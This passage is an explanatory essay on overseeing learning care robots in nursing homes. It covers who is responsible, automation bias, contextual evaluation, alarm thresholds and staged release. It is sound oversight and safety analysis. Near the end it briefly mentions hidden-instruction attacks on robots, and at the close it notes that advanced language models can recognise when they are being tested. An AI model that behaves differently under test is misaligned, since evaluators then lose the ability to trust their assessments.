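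*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a partly different list of what an effective overseer needs: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A nurse at the end of a double shift may be too tired for self-control, and a manager who wants good exercise figures may have the wrong intentions. Someone who meets these conditions can prevent harm. The duty to answer matters after harm has happened, when a daughter asks why nobody stepped in, but it also gives the overseer a reason to look beforehand.

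### Six candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Knows the software, not the residents | Little for any one home | Can change the software, not a resident's care | For the product |
| Engineer | Can read logs and versions, but does not see distress | Some, shared with other equipment | Can switch the robot off | For maintenance |
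| Nurse | Knows the residents, not the robot's policy | Minutes between tasks | Can send the robot away | For her patients' care |
| Manager | Sees summaries | Little | Can restrict or remove the robot | For the whole home |
| Relative | Knows one resident | Visiting hours | At most, can decide for that resident | None towards the other residents |
| Resident | Knows her own distress | All day | Can decide about her own reminders | None |

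The engineer, who may work for a hospital or several nursing homes, can see in the log how often the robot insists, but not whether the residents mind. The nurse can tell this, but she sees too few reminders to notice the pattern. The manager has the most authority in the building but may judge the robot by its success rate alone.

The resident knows best how the reminders feel, but it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for a robot that pesters her. A relative who visits on Sundays can speak up for one resident but cannot watch over the other 29.

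No candidate meets all four conditions, although the home could give a nurse much of what she lacks through training, time and access to the log. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that several overseers must coordinate, and that an intervention must be feasible as well as permitted. A nurse who is allowed to stop the robot from learning still can't do so if the only switch is in a web portal and the colleague with the password is on holiday.

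### Matthias's responsibility gap

If nobody meets all the conditions, perhaps nobody is responsible for what the robot learns. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued for something close to this, and his argument has five premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator answers for the machine while it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
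3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use. The manufacturer cannot predict what its surroundings will teach it, and the machine has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because it has better information, acts too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot handle the same tasks.

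Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for a growing class of machine actions. In one of his examples, an imagined version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched the dog on.

The nursing-home robot does not fit this argument well. Its manufacturer cannot predict any single reminder, but it could have forecast how often the robot would come to insist. Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote, saying that a statistical forecast does not guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. But people are often responsible for risks. A home that leaves a wet floor unmarked is responsible if a resident slips, even though it could not have known which resident would.

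Premise 4 is also doubtful here. Matthias remarks that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. That is true if the expert must approve every reminder, but reviewing the robot for an hour or two each week preserves most of its usefulness. On premise 5, a home can do without a robot that learns how to nag, since it can buy one with a fixed reminder.

The most important reply concerns premise 1. People can be responsible for an outcome they no longer control if they were responsible for losing control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the examples of a driver who is too drunk to avoid an accident but chose to drink knowing that she would drive, and a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and then cannot blame the coin. A home that lets a robot learn among frail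 people without measuring distress has made a similar choice. Because it chose not to check what the robot had learned, it can't use not knowing as an excuse.

This reply makes people answerable for deploying and supervising the robot, but it does not treat each reminder as someone's own act. It also works only where somebody could have foreseen the kind of harm. If the manufacturer tested the robot properly, the home monitored it properly and something unforeseeable still happened, nobody is to blame. Matthias accepts such cases with ordinary machines, as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm and society bears the loss. The responsibility gap therefore exists but is much smaller than he thought, and monitoring shrinks it further by making more harms foreseeable.

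### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory started from the demand, in the debate on autonomous weapons, that humans keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. They argue that such control requires more than the presence of a person who can press a button, and they set two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons. One can check this by asking what the system would do if the facts or reasons were different. For example, image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The reminder robot has a similar defect. It tracks whether residents stand up and not whether they are willing to, so it fails the tracking condition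 even with a nurse beside it.

A rule that lets the robot insist only with residents who have requested it partly fixes this. If a resident withdraws her request, the robot stops insisting for that reason, but it still does not respond to distress that she keeps to herself.

Tracing means that responsibility for an outcome leads back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understood the system and their own part in it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. He has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so responsibility may lead back to them if they did their work badly. Similarly, a manager who accepts a software update should ask what it changes, and the manufacturer should make it possible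 to find out.

The theory leaves open whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. If the manager cares only about exercise figures, the insistent robot tracks the manager's reasons very well. The home therefore first has to decide that the residents' reasons count. The theory can then help the home check whether the robot responds to those reasons.

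### When the nearest person takes the blame

Tracing responsibility back to a person can also go wrong, because the easiest person to find is often the one who was closest to the robot. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

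Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board, shows how little an overseer with formal authority may be able to do. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

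A nurse could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a resident gets up angrily to escape the robot and falls. The duty roster lists the nurse as the robot's supervisor, and the log records her as ten metres away. Nobody told her that the robot now insists 95 per cent of the time, and she could not have changed that. Schellmann (2026) reports in *AI enters the exam room* that nurses already carry the risk when AI alerts are wrong.

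Elish selected her accidents to explain an idea, so they do not show how often this happens. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. A home could similarly protect its nurses by examining the log before it names anyone.

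People who supervise without real power may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and that their actions had less to do with the crash. Calling a nurse a supervisor can therefore expose her to blame without making her more watchful.

### Do people catch a machine's errors?

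Even a well-placed overseer may trust the machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested AI tools that help nurses recognise patients about to have an emergency. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary by an organisation of nursing leaders, gives the sample as 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent, but wrong ones sharply reduced it, so a tool that helps on most days can make a nurse perform worse than usual when it fails.

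Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with doctors who had been trained in AI and could choose whether to consult it. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, each doctor worked on six cases, and half of the doctors received advice with planted errors in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3 per cent accuracy, against 84.9 per cent for those given error-free advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points.

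Experience helps somewhat in resisting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

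Asking the machine for an explanation may make human oversight worse. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

These experiments tested on-screen advice, not robots, and their error rates were very high. A nurse whose robot is wrong once in a thousand actions might trust it less blindly than the radiologists trusted their software, because she would have months to learn how it behaves. But she might also stop checking it altogether. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, mentions the worry that people who no longer take part in decisions become worse at noticing errors, but found no systematic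 forward-looking tests of this.

Results from live use can also differ from results on finished images. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8 per cent of the time before they saw the AI result and 69.2 per cent afterwards. The software's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on who scanned the patients. Five patients are far too few for a general estimate, but a care robot's performance could similarly depend on who positions it or speaks to it.

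The same review recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that a later reader can see when the AI result led a clinician to abandon a correct judgement. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians first assess the patient independently and practise with deliberately wrong advice. In the nursing home, a nurse could note how upset a resident seems before seeing the robot's estimate. The manager could also plant a week of falsified reports once a year to see whether anyone objects.

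### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each action before the robot takes it, watch the robot live with the power to stop it, or review its behaviour afterwards. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes: errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. Approving each action makes errors of commission more likely because the robot has already proposed what to do, while watching live mostly leads to errors of omission.

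For physical assistance, a person should approve the start and then watch live. Before a lifting robot moves a resident from bed to chair, a nurse can check that the sling is right and the resident is ready, then stay within reach of the stop button. A fall takes a second or two, and no later review can undo it. But watching takes up the nurse's attention. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, one caregiver pointed out that a robot that helps patients into bed still needs watching, so it may save little time.

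Conversation moves too fast for a person to approve each remark, and a nurse who listened to every exchange would leave the resident no privacy. Reviewing a sample afterwards works better, provided the resident can end the conversation at once and the robot passes certain subjects, such as chest pain or a wish to die, straight to a person. Some bad remarks will still reach residents before anybody reads them. That may be too great a risk for residents who might believe anything the robot says, in which case the home should restrict the robot to approved phrases.

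Slow drift is visible only in review. Suppose the share of insistent reminders rises from 50 per cent by one point a week. A nurse watching all 30 reminders on one morning would expect 15 insistent ones at the start and 18 after ten weeks, but the count typically varies by about three through chance alone. Approving each reminder would not reveal the trend either.

### What nurses and caregivers ask for

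Tan, Chan and Taye (2026), in *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, interviewed 16 registered nurses on four general medical wards of a public hospital in Singapore. The nurses wanted to be able to take control. One said that robots can malfunction and that "we as humans should know how to override it and take over". They also asked for quick technical help and for hands-on training, in protected time during working hours, before they had to use a robot. Another nurse wondered whether a robot would be "a helping hand or extra workload".

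From these interviews, Tan and colleagues conclude that hospitals should define who monitors a robot's performance, responds to malfunctions, reports incidents, maintains the equipment, reviews safety data and decides when a human must step in. This list is nearly a job description for the responsible person, but the researchers' recommendation goes further than the interview remarks they quote.

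The nurses were all women aged 21 to 32, and none had used such robots routinely. They had seen demonstrations and small pilots, mostly of robots that carried supplies or played educational material. The interviews took place between October 2023 and June 2024, before many of the language models that now run on robots were released. The interviews are good evidence of what young nurses expect to need, but nurses who have spent a year with a robot might have different priorities.

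Other nurses have similar worries about AI in general. In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, 10 of 14 nurses spoke of distrust or the danger of relying on AI too much, and 9 of 14 talked about learning, including gaps in their own training.

*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* has a much larger sample of 152 caregivers in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. They watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with walking. On a seven-point scale, the bed robot's average overall rating was 5.5 in the United States and 6.1 in Mexico and Chile, and the walking robot's was 6.1 and 6.6. The caregivers liked the robots, but many wanted staff to be able to intervene and people to keep final responsibility for health decisions.

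They also worried about who would take the blame for a robot's mistake, and one listed the manufacturer, hospital, therapist and programmer as candidates. Some feared that nurses who no longer take vital signs by hand would lose the skill and so become worse at noticing a robot's mistakes. Caregivers in both groups were sceptical about using robots with psychiatric patients and children, who may not understand what the robot is.

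The differences among robots and among countries were small, and the caregivers judged the robots from videos rather than from working with them. The ethics questions were optional, so people with strong opinions may have written more. Neither study covered robots that change their behaviour after delivery. A nurse who wants to know how to override a robot is probably thinking of a sudden malfunction, and an override button does little about behaviour that the robot learns gradually over weeks.

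### One care home with ten robots

Suppose a large home has 300 residents and ten reminder robots, each serving 30 residents. If every visit lasts three minutes, watching all the visits live would take 15 hours of staff time each morning. If a nurse had to approve every insistent reminder and the robots proposed one on 95 per cent of visits, she would receive 285 requests a day. The home therefore has to rely mainly on alarms and review.

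Ten robots also produce ten times as many false alarms. The test for insistent reminders would raise a false alarm somewhere in the home every day and a half with a threshold of 4, and about every 11 days with a threshold of 6. If the home uses the threshold of 6 and adds the distress tests from the single robot, both the combined one and the one for each resident, it can expect a false alarm of some kind about every three days, which one person can handle.

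The responsible person could be a senior nurse, with a trained deputy for nights and holidays. She knows the residents, and the home can give her access to the logs and the authority to change the robots' settings. The technician explains the software to her, and the manager is accountable for the whole arrangement, including any posts the law requires.

| Event | Who receives it | How soon they act | What they may do |
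|---|---|---|---|
| A resident objects or looks distressed | Nearest nurse or carer | At once | Stop the robot and switch its learning off |
| Alarm about one robot's actions | Senior nurse | The same day | Read the log and restore the approved policy |
| Distress alarm about one resident | Senior nurse and the resident's own nurse | Before the next morning's reminder | Bar insistence for that resident |
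| Action alarms from two robots on one day | Senior nurse, technician and manufacturer | Within an hour | Switch learning off on all ten and reverse the latest update |
| Monthly review | Manager, senior nurse and a residents' representative | At the meeting | Approve a new policy or switch learning back on |

The deadline is short when two robots raise action alarms on the same day because the alarms probably share a cause, such as a software update. If false alarms are independent, two or more will coincide only about once in eight months. Harm also adds up faster when more robots change. One robot that switches from 50 to 95 per cent insistence distresses about two more residents a day, so waiting until the afternoon is tolerable. If all ten switch, the increase is more than 20 a day.

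Anyone on duty may switch learning off, but only the monthly meeting may switch it back on, because a hasty restart could bring the distress back, while stopping too often means some missed exercise. A robot that has already learned to insist would keep doing so after learning is switched off, so the switch should also restore the last policy the home approved.

If each alarm takes half an hour and each robot needs ten minutes of routine review a week, the senior nurse needs just under three hours a week. Those hours should include some time with residents, because a job that consists only of dismissing false alarms is hard to do well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that overseers are more likely to have the right intentions if their work is motivating and satisfying. The manager has to protect this time on the roster. If he cancels it whenever the ward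 is short of staff and a robot then drifts unnoticed for a month, he is responsible, even though her name is on the list.

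## Regular evaluation in the place of use

The senior nurse can see from the log that a robot now insists more often, but not whether this is good for the people it visits. To find that out, somebody has to do a contextual evaluation, which means judging the robot's behaviour in the particular place where it works, on the task it does there and with the group of people it serves.

### What a test before sale leaves open

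The manufacturer can test the reminder robot only as delivered, before it has learned to insist. Switching learning off solves this problem, but the robot has still not been tested where it is used. The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) criticised developers for testing care robots mainly in laboratories, which cannot reproduce how complex and variable everyday care is. It found hardly any studies of how older people use social robots in real life. More home studies exist now, though many last only days. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* makes a similar point about hospitals, where patients move and surroundings change without warning. It lists governance after deployment among the remaining barriers.

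Small tests also miss rare harm. Suppose insistent reminders cause one fall per 1,000. A test of 300 such reminders would record no falls about three times out of four, yet a home with 30 residents would have about ten falls a year.

Some developers of medical AI do not test whether their systems still work when inputs or surroundings change. UCSF's *New Research Calls for Stronger Safety Tests in Biomedical AI* reports on a review of more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems trained on health data. Nearly a third had no such testing, known as robustness testing. These models do jobs such as analysing scans, so the figure does not describe robots.

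Approval before sale remains necessary for anything that does not depend on the residents. No care home can test whether a battery catches fire.

### Insistence on a rehabilitation ward and in a dementia unit

Suppose a hospital puts one reminder robot on a rehabilitation ward, where patients practise walking after hip operations, and an identical one in a dementia unit.

| | Rehabilitation ward | Dementia unit |
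|---|---|---|
| Gentle reminder gets the person up | 50% | 40% |
| Insistent reminder gets the person up | 75% | 45% |
| Gentle reminder causes distress | 4% | 4% |
| Insistent reminder causes distress | 8% | 35% |

Insisting earns more reward in both places, so both robots learn to do it on 95 per cent of visits. An engineer who compares them will find the same software behaving the same way, but the effects on patients differ. On the rehabilitation ward, insisting produces about six extra exercise sessions for each additional person it upsets, while in the dementia unit it produces one extra session for about every six additional people it upsets.

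The two groups also differ in what they have agreed to and what they understand about the robot. A patient on the rehabilitation ward has agreed on a goal with her physiotherapist and knows why the robot keeps asking. She may be annoyed in the morning and glad by the evening. A man with advanced dementia has not accepted distress in exchange for any benefit. He may have forgotten that he said no a minute ago, so to him the robot is a strange machine that will not move away from his chair.

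But whether a robot should insist depends on the patient as well as the ward. A rehabilitation patient whose new hip has become infected may refuse because it hurts, and a robot that presses her could do serious harm. A woman in the dementia unit may love walking but forget the request before she stands up, so a second friendly prompt helps her do what she wants. Approving insistence for rehabilitation and banning it for dementia would be wrong for both women.

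### The baseline and the review dates

An evaluation needs a baseline. For the first two weeks, the nursing home could leave the robot unused while nurses give the reminders as usual and note who exercises and who becomes upset. Without this record, staff may blame the robot for too many problems or too few. For the next two weeks, the robot would give only gentle reminders, with its learning switched off. The home would then switch learning on within the limits it has set. Comparing the three periods helps to separate the effect of having a robot from the effect of what it learns, unless something else also changes, such as the weather or the staff.

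Two weeks of daily reminders to 30 residents give 420 observations. If 4 per cent of reminders cause distress, the measured rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, compared with almost four points for a single day. An inspector who visits on one morning therefore learns very little about how often the robot upsets people.

The home should set its limits before it sees any results, because a manager who likes the robot will find reasons to accept almost any figure afterwards. Suppose it sets a limit of 8 per cent for distress over two weeks. A robot with a true rate of 4 per cent would almost never exceed the limit, while one with a true rate of 12 per cent would exceed it about 99 times in 100. As with the statistical alarms, these figures assume that one resident's distress does not upset the others.

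A system can perform well on average while one person suffers. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes "non-compensatory" safety gates, meaning that good results elsewhere cannot offset a failure at any one gate. In the paper's hypothetical example, a voice system follows up Somali-speaking patients after surgery, and a single missed warning sign can stop its release even though its average performance is good. The proposal is untested and does not concern robots, but the principle suits care well.

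The nursing home could apply it by also setting a limit for each resident, for example distress on more than three mornings out of 14. If every resident's true rate is 4 per cent, about one review in 18 will flag somebody by chance. Such a mistake does little harm, because the robot only has to leave that resident alone until a nurse has looked into it.

The first review should be held two weeks after learning begins, since the robot takes about six days to learn to insist. Further reviews could follow after three months and then every six months, in addition to the monthly meeting to read the logs. The dates should be fixed because slow drift may never trigger a review otherwise, and residents who have given up objecting will not complain.

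| Occasion | What to measure | Who measures | Result that requires action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Exercise and distress without the robot, then with learning off; stop button and sensors | Ward nurse and technician | The robot does not start if a safety check fails or distress exceeds a limit |
| Fixed date | The same, plus what residents, relatives and staff report | A nurse from another ward | Restriction for a resident over the individual limit; rollback if the average exceeds 8% |
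| Alarm | Share of insistent reminders, and how the affected residents react | Senior nurse | Rollback if the robot has left its approved range |
| Update | Replies of the old and new versions to the same recorded situations | Technician and senior nurse | Rollback after one critical failure, such as ignoring chest pain |
| New user group | A new baseline for the people who have joined | A nurse who knows them | Gentle reminders only until the baseline is complete |
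| Complaint | That resident's log entries, and those of residents in a similar condition | Somebody outside the ward | Restriction at once; withdrawal if a serious injury could happen again |

To check an update, the technician could play 200 recorded situations to the old and new versions and give the nurse every pair of replies that differ. This test will not show how residents react to the new replies, so a home with ten robots should first install the update on one of them for two weeks. If the update raises distress from 4 to 12 per cent, the trial will upset residents about 34 more times than usual, compared with about 340 if all ten robots had the update. The trial robot must work with a mixed group of residents, because staff will learn little about the dementia unit from a robot in the wing for the fittest people.

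### When to restrict, roll back or withdraw

A restriction makes sense when the harm comes from one kind of action or affects a few people. Rollback, which restores the last approved policy or model, makes sense when the new version is worse than the old one. It will not help if the residents have changed but the robot has not. For example, ten residents with advanced dementia may find the robot frightening even under the approved policy, and the home then needs a restriction or a new policy.

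The home should withdraw the robot if no available version stays within the limits, or if a failure could cause serious injury and nobody can prevent it from happening again. It should also withdraw the robot if it has caused serious harm and the log is too poor for anyone to work out why. A resident who has talked to the robot every morning for a year may miss it, so somebody should plan who will visit her instead.

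Care staff sometimes withdraw a robot without any formal review. For *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, Li (2022) interviewed a caregiver at a nursing home in Suzhou, China, where a company had tried out a robot that dealt with urination and defecation. Users had to lie still in a particular position, and the robot rubbed against their skin. It worked so badly that the staff went back to doing the job themselves.

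This is one caregiver's account, but a place-of-use evaluation should produce results like it. A healthy volunteer in a laboratory can lie still for ten minutes without getting sore. A written review would also have given the company and other homes a record they could use.

Many care providers have no such procedure even for software. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, notes that providers who buy ready-made AI tools often cannot monitor effectively whether those tools remain useful. Stanford Health Care uses a framework called FURM ("fair, useful and reliable AI models") to assess tools such as a risk prediction model for cancer patients. A hospital can therefore organise its own assessments, but a nursing home would have to borrow or hire the statisticians and engineers that a university hospital already has.

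### Methods for judging the ethical effects

A distress count covers only part of what ethical monitoring should examine. A resident may be calm while a robot films her getting dressed. Several methods cover a fuller set of questions, and they differ in what they examine and what they produce for the evaluators.

In 2013, the philosopher of technology Aimee van Wynsberghe published a care-centred version of value-sensitive design, which builds technology around what matters to the people it affects. In this version, evaluators describe the place, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot, then ask how the robot changes attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, which the political theorist Joan Tronto considers essential to good care. For the reminder robot, they would discover that a nurse who reminds a resident to exercise also notices that the resident's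 ankle is swollen, while the robot detects only whether the resident stands up.

Van Wynsberghe used the method to compare a robot that lifts patients by itself with an exoskeleton that helps a nurse lift them. The exoskeleton preserves more contact between nurse and patient. She also used the method to design a robot that handles urine samples from children receiving chemotherapy. Both exercises show that the method can guide a choice between designs, but she did not follow a learning robot through months of use in either one.

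Later, van Wynsberghe and Li argued that looking at one robot and one person is too narrow. Their human-robot-system interaction model, part of Li's thesis, places the robot between the patient and the whole network of people who provide care. For example, a bed that drives itself to the operating theatre transports the patient well, but the nurse who used to walk beside it also calmed the patient. In the nursing home, evaluators using the model would ask whether nurses see residents less often now that the robot gives the reminders. The model helps evaluators find such effects but sets no limit at which a robot has to stop.

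MEESTAR, which Arne Manzeschke and colleagues developed in Germany in 2013 for technology that assists older people, produces a clearer verdict. Participants in a workshop consider seven dimensions: care, self-determination, safety, justice, privacy, participation and people's understanding of themselves. They examine each for the individual, the organisation and society, and assign one of four stages:

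1. The use is ethically unobjectionable.
2. It raises ethical issues that people can deal with in practice.
3. It is so sensitive that it needs constant attention, or should not go ahead.
4. It should be rejected.

The insistent robot might reach stage 3 for self-determination, because residents cannot easily get away from it. It might also reach stage 3 for justice if six people suffer nearly all the distress. Repeating the workshop after six months would show whether the stage had changed. However, the stages have no numerical definitions, so a different group might rate the same robot differently. Research teams have mostly used MEESTAR on technology still in development, so participants have had to imagine much of what would happen.

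UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a long questionnaire, primarily for officials who buy AI systems. It asks whether AI is a proportionate solution, and then covers safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and public understanding. One question is whether users can opt out of the system's output, correct it or reverse it. The manufacturer might answer that any resident can say no, but a nurse would add that residents who cannot walk still have to listen to the robot because they cannot leave.

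The questionnaire is a "living document" that the project team should revisit at regular intervals after deployment. It includes a question about which features have changed since an earlier assessment, which is useful for a robot that learns. But UNESCO does not specify how long the intervals should be or which answers should lead to withdrawal, and it leaves much of this to the buyer.

| Method | What it asks | What it produces | Use with care robots |
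|---|---|---|---|
| Care-centred design | How does the robot change good care? | Design requirements or a comparison of robots | Lifting robots on paper; design of a urine-sample robot |
| Human-robot-system model | How does it change the work and roles around the patient? | A map of effects on the care system | Conceptual scenarios |
| MEESTAR | How serious are the problems in seven dimensions? | A stage from 1 to 4 for each | Mostly workshops during development |
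| Ethical impact assessment | Is the purchase justified, and who may suffer from it? | A completed questionnaire with planned remedies | No published trial seems to exist |

No published study seems to show that any of these methods led a care home to restrict or withdraw a robot already in use. The reason to use them is the questions they raise, and their effect on residents is unproven. A home could complete the questionnaire before buying, use the care-centred questions while observing the robot, and record a MEESTAR stage at each fixed review. It would also need to write down in advance what it will do at stage 3, because otherwise the workshop may raise concerns without leading to any change.

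Who runs the evaluation may matter more than which method they choose. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) encourages organisations to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer to oversee assessment, auditing and continuous monitoring. It also proposes certification with regular monitoring and, if necessary, re-certification. UNESCO's member states adopted these provisions in 2021 but apply them voluntarily. A small nursing home could hardly afford its own ethics officer, but 20 homes could share one.

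### People who cannot easily speak for themselves

All these methods work best with people who can attend a workshop. Li points out that it is still unclear how much self-determination people with severe mental impairment can exercise when they struggle to make decisions. If evaluators rely on interviews, the residents the robot is most likely to upset will have the least influence on the result.

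Some residents who cannot follow a question in words can answer with pictures. Talking Mats, a communication aid from Scotland, lets a person place picture cards under symbols for liking, disliking or being unsure. A resident who cannot follow the question "Do you consent to repeated prompting?" may still put a picture of the robot under the symbol for disliking.

If people cannot use pictures either, trained staff can observe their reactions. PAINAD, a pain scale for advanced dementia, gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be comforted. In Dementia Care Mapping, an observer records every five minutes what people are doing and how they seem to feel. Neither method was designed for robots, and a high pain score may have a cause unrelated to the robot, such as a toothache. The home therefore needs to compare the results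 with those from mornings when the robot is not used.

Suppose the robot visits a woman on 20 randomly chosen mornings out of 40, with its policy fixed. An observer notes distress on 12 of the mornings with the robot and on four without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 2 per cent of the time, so this is good evidence that the visits upset her. The home should not continue for 40 mornings if she is terrified on the first, and a nurse must be free to end the trial at once.

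Relatives can add what the resident used to like and what a certain gesture means, but their views cannot simply replace hers. Family members often rate the quality of life of people with dementia lower than those people do themselves. They may also have firm ideas about robots that the resident does not share. The Bioethics Commission mentions observations that some people prefer a robot to a human for help with intimate care, which a well-meaning daughter might find unthinkable.

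The Commission also wants evaluations to include professional and family caregivers. Caregivers should report what they saw separately from what they think it means. For example, the observation "she turned her head away three times" leaves room for explanations other than "she hates the robot."

### Releasing a robot in stages

A home can reduce the harm from a bad robot by giving it authority gradually. One approach is to base that authority on experience, as in Eide and Holt's proposal to reduce supervision after 400 hours with few interventions. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that this is insufficient for robots that act on the body, which must show competence but whose authority should also depend on how well people can recover from a credible failure.

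Under one definition, a failure is recoverable if people can detect it, interrupt the action, and reverse or treat the harm, and if the possible consequences stay within bounds. If a robot that repositions patients fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict it, have it redesigned or refuse to authorise it.

This would rightly treat a delivery cart and a lifting robot differently even if their records were equally good, because the cart can go back after a wrong turn, but the lifting robot cannot undo a patient's fall.

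The reminder robot does well on three of the four criteria, because a nurse can send it away, comfort the resident and usually limit the harm to an unpleasant morning. It does badly on detection if the home does not measure distress, and mild harm that nobody notices can add up to serious harm. Liu and Liu designed their framework for physical action, but the detection criterion is just as useful for a robot that only talks. They describe the framework as conceptual and say it needs empirical validation.

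*Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots: from cyber-physical risk to safe clinical implementation*, a 2026 perspective article in *npj Health Systems*, presents a framework with six safety gates. According to Nandi (2026) in *Six Safety Gates for the Next AI-Powered Healthcare Robots*, the framework recommends safety checks throughout a robot's life cycle, because a software flaw or cyberattack can cause physical harm. The framework requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs. Testers should also try to trick the robot with misleading text, images and sounds, and its input filters should assess meaning instead of just blocking certain words.

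These safeguards address a danger that the review cycle above could easily miss. A nurse who observes 420 ordinary reminders will not find out how the robot responds when a visitor shows it a sign with a hidden instruction. Tests against trickery, in turn, would not reveal that the robot has learned to insist, because it learned this from genuine inputs. A home needs both kinds of evaluation, and it will usually have to rely on the manufacturer or an outside laboratory to run the simulated attacks.

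In the clearest medical example in Nandi's report, SRT-H, a surgical robot that takes instructions in natural language, independently performed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Such robots are still early in development, and moving from these experiments to living patients requires several stages, with the right to stop at each one.

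### Short pilots and novelty

A pilot can be misleading if it ends too soon. If the share of insistent reminders drifted up by one percentage point a week, it would rise only from 50 to 52 per cent in two weeks, a change that could easily be due to chance.

People's reactions also change. Some residents may get up in the first month because the robot is new and amusing, then start to ignore it. Others may fear it at first and grow fond of it. A short pilot can therefore make a robot look better or worse than it will be in longer use.

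Novelty can also distort what the robot's software learns. Suppose insistent reminders work 65 per cent of the time for the first 30 days and 45 per cent of the time after that, while gentle reminders work 50 per cent of the time throughout. If the software gives all past reminders equal weight, the good results from about 855 insistent reminders in the first month keep their average above 50 per cent for about another 90 days. During that time, the robot continues to insist even though gentle reminders would get more people up.

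Giving recent reminders more weight would shorten the delay, but it would also make the robot react more strongly to a few unusual days. The review after three months should therefore compare success week by week, because an average over the whole period would hide the decline, as the software's own count does.

Staff behave differently during pilots too. A manufacturer may send an engineer who fixes every problem within minutes, and nurses may stay close to the robot because they know researchers are watching. The home should repeat the main measurements on a weekend, with the usual number of staff, after the engineer has left.

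### Models that suspect a test

Another doubt about evaluations is that advanced language models can recognise signs of a test. The evidence comes from software agents, and nobody has shown the effect in care robots. The reminder robot's software is far too simple to do this, but a robot that runs on a large language model might recognise a test from an empty ward, an actor in a wheelchair and an improbable emergency.

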